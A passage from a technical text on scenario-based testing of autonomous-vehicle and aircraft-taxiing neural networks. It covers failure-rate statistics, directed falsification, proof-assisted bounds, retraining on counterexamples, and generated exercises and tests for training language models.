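Mozumder and colleagues had no precise specification of a correct image for RBT4DNN, so they independently assessed random samples from every generator. An engineer can do the same with any generated set. The sample sizes below assume 10,000 images and the validator from the calculation above, which would accept about 6,900 and reject about 3,100. The margins are for 95 percent confidence.

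1. **Write the questions.** Ask whether the image belongs to the task and what it shows, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Hide the intended label and the network's output. Have two people assess each image and a third settle disagreements. Report how often they disagreed, because dropping those images leaves only the easier ones.
2. **Check the assessors.** Mix in 50 real photographs and 20 obviously invalid images. If people reject several of the real photographs, the question is unclear or the images are too small.
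3. **Sample 200 accepted images.** If 10 are invalid, the invalid share is 5 percent, give or take 3 points. If none are, it is probably below 1.5 percent.
4. **Sample 200 rejected images.** If 120 are valid, the validator has thrown away about 1,860 valid images, give or take 210. Look for features they have in common, such as darkness or an unusual vehicle.
5. **Sample 200 failures, or check all of them if there are fewer.** A small share of invalid images can cause most of the failures. If the network fails on 2 percent of the valid images and half of the invalid ones, the accepted set produces about 130 genuine failures and 175 false ones.
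6. **Test the validator on 60 real images of rare events.** If it accepts all 60, it probably rejects fewer than 5 percent of such images. If it rejects many, use rules on the scene description for these events instead.

Steps 2 to 5 involve at most 670 images. If two people each spend ten seconds on every image, that takes less than four hours of work in total, plus time to settle disagreements. The engineer should draw new samples whenever she changes the generator or the validator. If she uses the audited images to adjust the validator's threshold, she shouldn't also count them as evidence that it works.

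## Testing a component and interpreting the failure rate

Once the engineer trusts her generator, she can run the component on the generated inputs and count the failures. The failing inputs help her find out what goes wrong. Estimating how often the component fails takes more care, because the count depends on how she chose the inputs.

### Random tests under chosen conditions

The simplest campaign tests the component on random scenes from a scenario program, then repeats the test with versions that fix certain conditions. Fremont and colleagues did this with SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in images. They wrote Scenic programs for scenes with one, two, three and four cars, at any time of day and in the default mix of weather. They trained the network on 1,000 images from each program and tested it on another 50 from each. They then fixed the time and weather to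 produce two specialised test sets.

| Test images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any time and weather | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Sunny, at noon | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| Rainy, at midnight | 72.8 | 92.8 |

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that correctly mark a car, and recall is the share of cars that the network finds. Recall was about the same on rainy nights as in the general test, so the network did not miss many more cars. But it drew more wrong boxes, about 35 for every 100 cars, compared with 16 at noon in the sun. In a braking system, such errors could make the car brake unnecessarily.

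Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few rainy nights, since rain is less common than sunshine in the default weather. Their test changed rain and darkness together, so it can't separate their effects. Two more test sets, one rainy at noon and one dry at midnight, would separate them. The general test set contains only 500 cars, so chance alone could shift precision by about three points. If the specialised sets were about as large, chance could explain the small advantage of sunny days, but not the ten-point drop on rainy nights.

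The same method can trace the cause of a single failure. In one image, the network detected three cars where there was only one. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of this scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision was 50.5 percent when they changed only the background and 80.3 percent when they changed only the car's model and colour, so the error had more to do with the car than with its surroundings. Further tests showed that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera also mattered. Among close-up images, varying the model made little difference.

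### Testing the whole car

A closed-loop test runs the whole system in simulation, so each decision affects what happens next. Fremont and colleagues tested a driving agent in the CARLA simulator this way. The agent has a planner and a controller but no perception component, so a neural network's mistakes don't affect the results.

In their scenario, the tested car turns right at a junction as its light turns green, while a crossing car runs the red light. Each simulation picks a junction at random from the map and gives the crossing car a speed between 5 and 12 metres per second. The light changes when the distance between the two cars reaches a value drawn uniformly from 10 to 30 metres. The safety rule requires the cars to stay more than 5 metres apart.

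Fremont and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps. The agent broke the rule in about 21 percent of the simulations on Town05 and 17 percent on Town03. Every simulation included a driver who runs a red light, so these rates don't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary traffic.

Most failures occurred when the light changed at a distance of 15 to 25 metres. Failures were also most common at junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues tested the agent again at such junctions and found that the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment. A developer can act on that finding more easily than on an overall failure rate.

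### Searching for failures

If failures are rare, most random simulations won't produce one, and each may take a minute or more. VerifAI, the tool that checked the CARLA simulations, can also direct the search for failures. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which a sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, a simulator runs the scene, and a monitor scores the run, for example by its robustness value (how far it stayed from breaking the rule).

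Some of VerifAI's samplers, including uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, ignore these scores. The Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the space evenly. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, it can start with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8.

Directed samplers use the scores to choose the next scene. The cross-entropy sampler divides each parameter's range into buckets, gives them equal probability at first, and then shifts probability towards the buckets that produced failures. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried scene and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks a scene where the predicted score is low or very uncertain.

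Dreossi and colleagues used directed search on a simulated car that has to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car changes lane when they are less than 15 metres away. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. The search showed that the network fails to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them is orange. The car then changes lane too late and crashes.

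A directed search can spend most of its time on one kind of failure. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, reduce this problem with a sampler that also rewards exploration. For each bucket it calculates

Q = f + √(2 ln t / T),

where f is the share of the bucket's runs that failed, T is the number of runs in that bucket, and t is the total number of runs. It then tests the bucket with the highest Q. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has had 20 failures in 40 runs and another has had none in five. Their Q values are 0.98 and 1.36, so the sampler tries the neglected bucket next. In seven scenarios based on common types of crash, this sampler found more failures than the Halton sequence. It found slightly fewer than the cross-entropy sampler, but they were more varied.

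Directed search makes the measured failure rate a poor estimate of the rate under random sampling. Suppose 10 percent of a program's scenes are foggy, and the braking system fails in half of the foggy scenes and 2 percent of the clear ones. Random sampling would give a failure rate of about 6.8 percent. A directed sampler that draws foggy scenes 80 percent of the time would give about 40 percent for the same system.

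The engineer can correct the rate if she knows how likely the sampler was to draw each scene. She weights each run by its probability under the program divided by its probability under the sampler. A failure in fog counts as 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth of a failure, and a failure in clear weather counts as 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 failures. In 1,000 directed runs with 400 failures in fog and four in clear weather, the weighted failures total 50 + 18 = 68, which again gives a failure rate of 6.8 percent.

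This correction fails if the sampler never tries some of the program's scenes. It also doesn't work directly for Viswanadha and colleagues' sampler, which always takes the bucket with the highest Q, so the others have zero probability on that run. It is simpler to use a directed search to find failures and a separate set of random runs to estimate the rate.

Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and the network failed on 38 of 1,000 settings of the cart and pole. They chose the settings with a search guided by the cart's score, so the 3.8 percent failure rate may overstate how often the network would fail on settings drawn evenly from the same ranges.

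### Estimating the failure rate

If the engineer draws n scenes independently and a share p of them fail, the true rate under her program probably lies within

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. If 21 percent of 2,000 simulations fail, the margin is 1.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 19.2 to 22.8 percent. The formula works well when there are at least about ten failures and ten passes.

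The interval covers only the randomness in drawing scenes from that program. The rate on Town03, 17 percent, lies outside the interval for Town05 because the two maps have different junctions. More simulations on Town05 would narrow its interval, but the engineer needs more maps to improve the prediction for a third town.

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the margin of error. Viswanadha and colleagues ran five simulators in parallel and completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in half an hour, which narrowed the intervals to between 44 and 61 percent of their former width. They calculated intervals only for the Halton sequence, which they treat as an approximation to random sampling, and not for their directed samplers.

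The engineer should set the number of runs in advance. If she checks the result after every run and stops when it looks good, she will report failure rates that are too low. She also needs new scenes after each repair, because a component corrected on 300 particular scenes may pass all 300 and still fail on similar ones.

### What a pass means

When no run fails, the formula above gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. The engineer can instead calculate the failure rate at which a clean result would become very unlikely, and use that as an upper bound. If the failure rate is p, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs.

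Suppose the braking system faces a stationary lorry in each of the 300 runs. If the car never breaks the rule, the result supports the claim that it does so in fewer than 1 percent of runs in this simulator, on scenes drawn from this program. It doesn't show that the car is safe, because a car that hits one lorry in 200 would still have a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 runs.

The claim also doesn't cover scenes that the program can't produce or dangers that the rule leaves out, such as needless braking on an empty road.

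A directed search that finds no failures gives no statistical bound on the failure rate, because its runs are not a random sample. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes searching for counterexamples from estimating a probability in this way. Finding no failures is still encouraging if the search was long and well designed.

### Adjusting the rate to real traffic

A test program often has a higher proportion of difficult scenes than real traffic does, so the engineer has to reweight the results. Suppose a braking system fails in 2 percent of dry scenes and 10 percent of wet ones. If half of the test scenes are wet, the overall failure rate is 6 percent. If 10 percent of real driving is in wet conditions, the reweighted rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent.

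With 1,000 runs in each condition, the 2.8 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Most of that comes from the dry runs, which carry nine-tenths of the weight, so extra dry runs would improve the estimate more than extra wet ones. The share of driving done in rain is also uncertain. The failure rate would be 2.4 percent if that share were 5 percent, and 3.6 percent if it were 20 percent.

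Reweighting corrects only for the features the engineer has measured. If the program's wet scenes all show light drizzle, giving them the right total weight won't reveal how the car performs in a downpour. She should also report the separate rates, since a driver in a rainy region would care more about the 10 percent than about the average.

### How many tests are enough

The number of random tests needed depends on their purpose. Estimating a failure rate near 21 percent to within one percentage point takes about 6,400 random runs. Predicting when further tests will stop reaching new parts of the software requires a different calculation.

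Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, give an upper bound for this purpose. They treat each statement in a program as something that every test runs, no test runs, or only some tests run. A program with n statements therefore has 3^n possible descriptions. Learning theory gives the number of random examples that are enough to find a nearly correct description:

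m ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. For a small program with 16 blocks of code, the bound is 199 tests when ε and δ are both 0.1. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the program, so large systems may need millions of tests.

Walkinshaw and colleagues checked the bound on 2,400 runs of an autonomous driving system in CARLA. For the 32 files they report, random samples of the recommended size (about 250 to 1,200 runs) covered almost exactly the same share of the code as all 2,400. For 99.7 percent of the Java classes they tested, doubling the recommended number of tests raised coverage by no more than ten percentage points.

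The bound is useful for ordinary software, such as the code that schedules a car's manoeuvres. It is much less informative for a neural network, which typically runs the same code on every image, whether or not it recognises the lorry, so a single image could cover all of that code. The bound also assumes that earlier results don't influence the choice of later tests, so it doesn't apply to directed search.

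### Proving part of the system correct

If an engineer can prove that some scenes are safe, she can spend her testing time on the others. Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, lets her divide a system into components and write a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. She can support a contract with random tests, a proof that Lean checks, or an explicit assumption.

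Their main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, because a bad camera reading can't move it outside the range of the other two.

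Both manufacturers' guarantees apply in 35 percent of the scenes. ScenicProver treats the perception system as accurate in these scenes and simulates only the other 65 percent. To combine perception with braking, it adds the upper bounds on their failure probabilities, so if perception works with probability at least p₁ and the brakes with at least p₂, both work with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Vin and colleagues assume that p₂ is 99 percent, so no amount of perception testing could raise the overall bound above 99 percent.

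After eight hours of testing, ScenicProver established that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 percent of cases, compared with 91.55 percent without the sensor guarantees. Both figures are lower bounds with 99.8 percent confidence. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without them.

In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. The proof covers 53 percent of the scenes, and after eight hours the bound was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent from testing alone. At the 99.9 percent confidence used here, it would take about 3,600 runs without a failure to give the first bound and about 1,800 to give the second. Since the proof covers just over half of the scenes, each simulated run counts for about two runs of testing alone.

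These bounds hold only if the assumptions do. The braking example is also simpler than a real car, because its camera returns the true distance plus a small random error instead of using a neural network to read images. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Testing against several rules

A car sometimes has to break one rule to obey another. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A test that checked only whether the car kept to its lane would count this as a failure.

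Searching for violations of several rules also needs care. Viswanadha and colleagues simulated a junction with five other vehicles and a separate distance rule for each. When they counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five rules, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. Their own sampler kept the rules separate and ranked them, so it could build on runs that broke one or two. With five simulators in parallel, it found runs that broke all five.

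Chang and colleagues' benchmark has 19 rules, which range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to keeping the ride comfortable. It ranks groups of rules by importance and gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. A drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In a small example with four rules, breaking the top rule adds 8 to the error value and breaking one of the two lowest adds 1, so a drive that breaks both has an error value of 9. The ranking matched people's preferences on 80.9 percent of the pairs of drives they compared. A perfect match is unlikely, since the people often disagreed with one another.

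The benchmark contains 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 based on reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving agents with a directed search and found at least one broken rule in 77 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. These figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving, because the search targeted violations, the scenarios were chosen more for variety than for frequency, and a minor breach counted as much as a crash.

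The error value is more informative than the failure rate, which barely distinguishes between scenarios when almost every run breaks a rule. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the agent trained by reinforcement learning broke a rule in about 97 percent of runs in both common scenarios and near-accidents. But its average error value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.134 in the common scenarios and 0.252 in the near-accidents.

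### From simulation to a test track

A failure in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the component being tested. Fremont, Kim and colleagues investigated this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a detailed simulation of the test track and a real car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates, and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

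About 2 percent of 1,294 simulations broke the rule. Fremont and colleagues chose seven of the simulated tests and repeated each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, as were all similar tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

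The simulation was useful for choosing track tests. Random choice would mostly have picked scenes that were safe in simulation, whereas the two tests that failed in simulation produced five violations in eight track runs, including a collision with the dummy. There were too few runs to estimate rates of agreement precisely. Even if those eight runs were independent, the confidence interval for five out of eight would be 24 to 91 percent. Repeating two tests also provides little evidence about other unsafe scenes.

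The one violation among the tests that were safe in simulation matters because about 98 percent of the simulations passed. If just 2 percent of those passing scenes were unsafe in reality, they would outnumber the scenes that were unsafe in both simulation and reality, and an engineer who tested only the simulated failures on the track would never find them.

Results also varied between runs of the same test. In one test, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for differences between track and simulation:

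- **Starting conditions.** An error in the satellite positioning could put the car in a slightly different place.
- **Movement.** The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model the effect of a slight slope correctly. A person also had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.
- **Sensor data.** The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated camera images were synthetic.
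- **Timing.** Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

To measure the remaining gap, Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, in a measure that combines metres and seconds, averaged between 5 and 11, compared with 1 to 4 between simulations of the same run. They conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

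The track runs also showed causes of failure that the failure count alone does not show. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way and overtaking. In the remaining unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car.

### Looking for the same scene in recordings

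Track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario, and about 25 runs took another half day. For a component that only interprets sensor data, the engineer may be able to find the same situation in existing recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) proposes searching labelled data with a Scenic program. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from single scenes to behaviour over time.

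Their algorithm searches the labels, which give each object's position and what it is doing, such as following a lane or turning. A stretch of recording matches the program if the program could have produced the opening scene and each object then does something the program allows at every step. Suppose the program makes a car change lane once it comes within a set distance of a stopped vehicle, with that distance drawn randomly from between 1 and 15 metres. If the recorded car is 10 metres away, the program allows it either to change lane or to continue. The recording may also contain vehicles and pedestrians that are not in the program.

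Kim and colleagues report that their algorithm was more accurate than commercial vision-language models at finding matching recordings, and orders of magnitude faster. It still depends on the labels, so if a label places a car in the wrong lane, the algorithm may miss a real match or accept a false one.

The engineer can run her neural network on the matching recordings to see whether the simulated failure also occurs with real images. The two failure rates aren't directly comparable, because the algorithm checks only whether a recording is possible under the program, not how probable it is. For example, the matches may include far more sunny days than the simulations did.

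Recordings are less useful for testing the whole braking system, because braking earlier would have changed what the camera saw afterwards. Some scenes may also be missing from the data. If she finds no overturned lorry in the recordings, she has to stage one on a track or leave the simulated failure unconfirmed.

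## Generating training data and retraining on failures

An engineer who has found failures can use her scenario program to generate more training images and retrain the network. To estimate a failure rate, she needs scenes in the proportions the car will meet in use, but her training set can contain far more hard cases than real traffic does. If one scene in a thousand shows an overturned lorry, a realistic set of 5,000 images will contain about five, which are probably too few to learn from, so she can generate 500 such images for training.

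This causes errors when an image is ambiguous. Suppose half of the training images show an overturned lorry, and the network gives a dark shape in fog a 90 percent chance of being one, or odds of 9 to 1. That may be correct for the training set, but if only one real scene in a thousand contains an overturned lorry, the odds on the road are 9 to 999, or about 0.9 percent. A car that acts on the 90 percent figure will often brake unnecessarily. The engineer can correct the network's output with the same calculation, but she also has to test each retrained network on ordinary scenes.

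### Adding overlapping cars

Networks that detect cars have trouble when one car partly hides another. Fremont and colleagues tested whether training on more examples of this would help SqueezeDet, the network from their weather tests. They trained one version on 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a published set of Grand Theft Auto V screenshots taken while the game's software drove around at random. For the other version, they replaced a random 250 of those images with Scenic images in which one car stands 4 to 10 metres behind another and slightly to one side. They trained each version eight times and tested it on 200 images of each kind.

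| Test result (%) | Trained on 5,000 Matrix images | Trained on 4,750 Matrix and 250 overlapping images |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall, overlapping cars | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Precision, Matrix images | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Recall, Matrix images | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, which is no more than the spread among the runs without the new images. If the spreads are standard deviations, a single pair of runs would show no gain about one time in five, but averaging eight runs gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain of roughly 0.7 to 11.5 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Fremont and colleagues also report average precision, which rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2. This is firmer evidence, with an interval of about 2 to 6 points.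 The small rise in recall could easily be due to chance.

On the Matrix images, average precision was 36.1 before the change and 36.0 after, so the network lost little or nothing on ordinary scenes. All eight runs used the same 250 new images and the same test images, so the intervals cover only the variation between training runs. Another set of new images from the same program might have helped more, or less.

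### From one misread image to new training data

The same researchers also retrained the network after studying one failure, an image in which it detected three cars instead of one. They wrote nine variants of the scene in three rounds, basing each round on the results of the previous one. Precision was 67.5 percent when the car could have any position and angle, 58.9 percent when it kept its original angle to the camera, and 52.4 percent when it also stayed close to the camera. With 150 images per variant, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the evidence that angle and closeness mattered is weaker than the evidence that the car's model and colour did.

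They then replaced 400 of the network's 4,000 training images and tested it on 400 new images from the original, general programs. The last column can be calculated from precision and recall.

| Replacement images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Wrong boxes per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 | 19 |
| Altered copies of the misread image | 78.7 | 92.1 | 25 |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4 | 91.6 | 13 |
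| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 | 18 |

The altered copies came from ordinary augmentation, which means cropping, flipping and blurring existing images. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to slight variations of one picture. Engineers normally augment a whole training set, so the result shows the risk of repeating a single failure 400 times but is little evidence about augmentation in general. The program for close cars at a shallow angle may have helped less for a similar reason, because its images varied less than those of close cars at any angle.

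The table does not show how much the results vary between runs. In the overlap experiment, precision varied by 2 to 6 points between runs of the same training procedure, so the 1.1-point gain for shallow angles could be due to chance. Even the 4.5-point gain for close cars needs confirmation from repeated runs.

### The aircraft taxiing system

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took a whole system, TaxiNet, through one cycle of testing, diagnosis and retraining. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing design that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

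Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. To test a wider range of situations, the researchers let it start up to 8 metres away and relaxed the rule so that it had to come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second simulation. Their Scenic program varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the combination of cloud and rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading.

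In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft satisfied the rule only 55.2 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent it left the runway altogether. Boeing had not told the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they had to infer the gaps from the failures. By plotting the results against each parameter, they found three main problems:

- **Early morning.** The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in dim light.
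- **An intersection.** It veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the painted markings.
- **Clear afternoons.** Its performance varied erratically after noon unless there were clouds. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image at these times. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the variation disappeared.

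They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then satisfied the rule every time, so the errors came from the network and not the controller.

For retraining, they generated new training sets of the same size as Boeing's.

| Training images | Runs that satisfied the rule (%) | Runs that left the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55 | 9.1 |
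| Random images from the test program | 82 | 3.9 |
| The same program, sampled evenly with a Halton sequence | 83 | 0.6 |
| More images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86 | 0.5 |

The failure rate fell from 45 to 14 percent, which Fremont and colleagues say is still far too high for a safety-critical system. Most of the improvement came from using varied images, which also removed the problems with time of day and cloud. Emphasising the difficult parts of the runway lowered the rate by only a few more percentage points. After that change, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres from the line and did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

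In another experiment, the researchers took the network with 82 percent success, added 20 percent more images, and continued its training. Success rose to 85 percent with ordinary images from the test program, stayed at 82 percent with images from a directed search that concentrated on failures, and fell to 73 percent with images of the intersection.

Too many intersection images can't be the whole explanation. The stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres supplied 10 percent of the original images and 25 percent after the addition, but it also supplied 25 percent of the training set that produced the best network. The researchers trained the best network from scratch and monitored its progress with ordinary images. They trained the other from an existing network, with extra intersection images in its monitoring set as well as its training set. Either difference might have affected the result.

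### Training on counterexamples

An engineer can also skip the diagnosis and add the failures directly to the training set. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) automates this as a loop. A sampler chooses a background, one to three cars, their positions, and settings such as brightness. An image generator pastes the cars onto the background, and the network tries to detect them. If the network's precision or recall on the image is below 75 percent, the image is treated as a counterexample and is added to the new training data, with labels taken from the scene description.

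The experiment began with a SqueezeDet model trained on 1,500 generated images. The model had a precision and recall of about 98 percent on ordinary test images. Four samplers then each produced 1,500 counterexamples, half of which were added to the training set and half kept for testing. The table shows the results on a mixture of test counterexamples from all four samplers.

| Added training images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
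|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| Counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 79.8 | 88.3 |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| Counterexamples kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7 | 88.2 |

The first row is necessarily low because the test set contains only images that the original network got wrong. A second network trained on the same data would make somewhat different mistakes, and would probably do better on these images without learning anything new. The comparison with altered copies is therefore more informative than the comparison with no additions. Counterexamples still gave precision 7 to 10 points higher than altered copies did. Three of the four counterexample sets also gave better recall, but the set from cross-entropy sampling, which concentrates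 on known failures, gave worse recall.

Dreossi and colleagues also recorded the features of each counterexample in an "error table" and used it to guide the sampler. In 10,000 attempts, this produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 from random sampling. Retraining with 250 images chosen this way raised precision to 76.6 percent and recall to 88.1 percent, about as much as retraining with 750 random counterexamples. The error table can also suggest explanations for the network's failures, but these need checking. In one set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car driving away on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera. To tell whether this combination is hard for the network, the engineer also needs to know how often it occurs among all generated images.

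Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing difficulty as an informal sign of increasing reliability. Accuracy on ordinary images also improved slightly. But three of the four networks from the third round had a precision of only 71 to 75 percent on the first round's test counterexamples, compared with 82 percent for the best first-round network. An engineer who tests only on the latest counterexamples would miss this drop.

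### Generated exercises for language models

Developers of language models now use a similar method to teach reasoning. They write one program that generates random problems and another that checks the answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that passed the check.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 such generators for subjects including algebra, logic, graphs and games. The user sets the difficulty (for example, the number of nodes in a graph), structure and presentation of the problems, and the generator randomises details such as the numbers in an equation. After training on generated mathematics, one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but a similar Llama model improved only from 45.1 to 46.2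 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error of each score.

A model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the difficulty separately for each of 400 problem generators. Each generator starts at the easiest level. When the model correctly answers at least 90 percent of the problems at the generator's current hardest level, the program adds a harder one, such as longer lists in a sorting task, and eventually drops the easiest levels. The model soon stopped learning from generators that always used easy problems, and it wasted many attempts on unsuitable problems when generators used a wide fixed range of difficulty.

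Many of the generators don't have to solve the problems they set. For an integration exercise, the program picks a random function f, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate. One answer, f, is therefore known in advance, as is the lorry's position in a scenario that a program generates. For a Sudoku puzzle, the program removes numbers from a complete grid and checks the model's answer against the rules, so it accepts any valid solution.

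Zeng and colleagues tested 1.5-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. One model had stopped improving on its original training data. Training it on the generated problems for about 1,100 hours of processor time raised its average score by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 hours on the original data added 0.49. They also tested models on problems from 50 generators kept out of training. Those scores rose as the number of training generators grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. A single generator can supply unlimited problems, so the variety of tasks matters as well as the amount of data.

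Zeng and colleagues wrote their generators by hand because they found it hard to get good ones from language models without human help. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *ReSyn*, automated the writing of generators and report that a 7-billion-parameter model improved by 27 percent in relative terms on BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark (a score of 10 would become 12.7). Their comparisons indicate that checking answers by program and increasing the variety of tasks both helped. Generated problems are also useful without reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a broad collection for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked completions.

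### Generated tests for programming tasks

When a language model learns to program, its reward usually depends on whether its program passes a set of tests, so weak tests reward wrong programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that retraces each path separately is fast enough on most random trees, which are shallow, but can be far too slow on a large tree that forms one long chain.

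GPT-4o wrote programs that generate test inputs for each of 26,600 competition problems. Some draw random values from the permitted ranges or balance the inputs between possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". Others target likely mistakes, as the long chain does. GPT-4o also wrote a validator, which checks every input against the problem's constraints. Up to eight correct human-written programs then compute the expected outputs. The tests are ready if two of these programs agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs.

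He and colleagues measured how many of the programs that passed their tests were correct. For programs by a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 42 percent with only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Adding the random and balanced inputs raised it to 65 percent, and adding the inputs aimed at mistakes raised it to 79 percent. With TACO, an existing set of tests, the share was 61 percent. On the hardest problems, TACO's share was 18 percent, so more than four-fifths of the rewards would have gone to wrong programs.

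They then trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with each set of tests and evaluated it on 105 others. With one attempt per problem, its score rose from 38.5 to 39.4 percent with the new tests and fell to 37.0 percent with TACO. With ten attempts, it rose from 56.2 to 64.8 percent with the new tests and to 57.1 percent with TACO. The gain from the new tests is equivalent to solving about one more problem with one attempt and nine more with ten, so it needs confirmation on a larger set. The method may also accept invalid tests, because GPT-4o may make the same mistake about a constraint in both the generator and the validator, and the human-written programs may still give the same output for an input that the problem forbids.

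### What learning theory guarantees

The original proposal for randomised formal methods suggests that convergence to the true concept might depend on constraining the distribution. The simplest guarantee of convergence is the general form of the bound that Walkinshaw and colleagues applied to test sets, where N was 3^n. If a learner chooses from N possible functions and finds one that fits all m training examples, that function's error rate is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

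m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

This result depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for a neural network trained on generated scenes.

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The examples are independent draws from one distribution | Yes with rejection sampling, but not with a directed search, a counterexample loop or adaptive difficulty |
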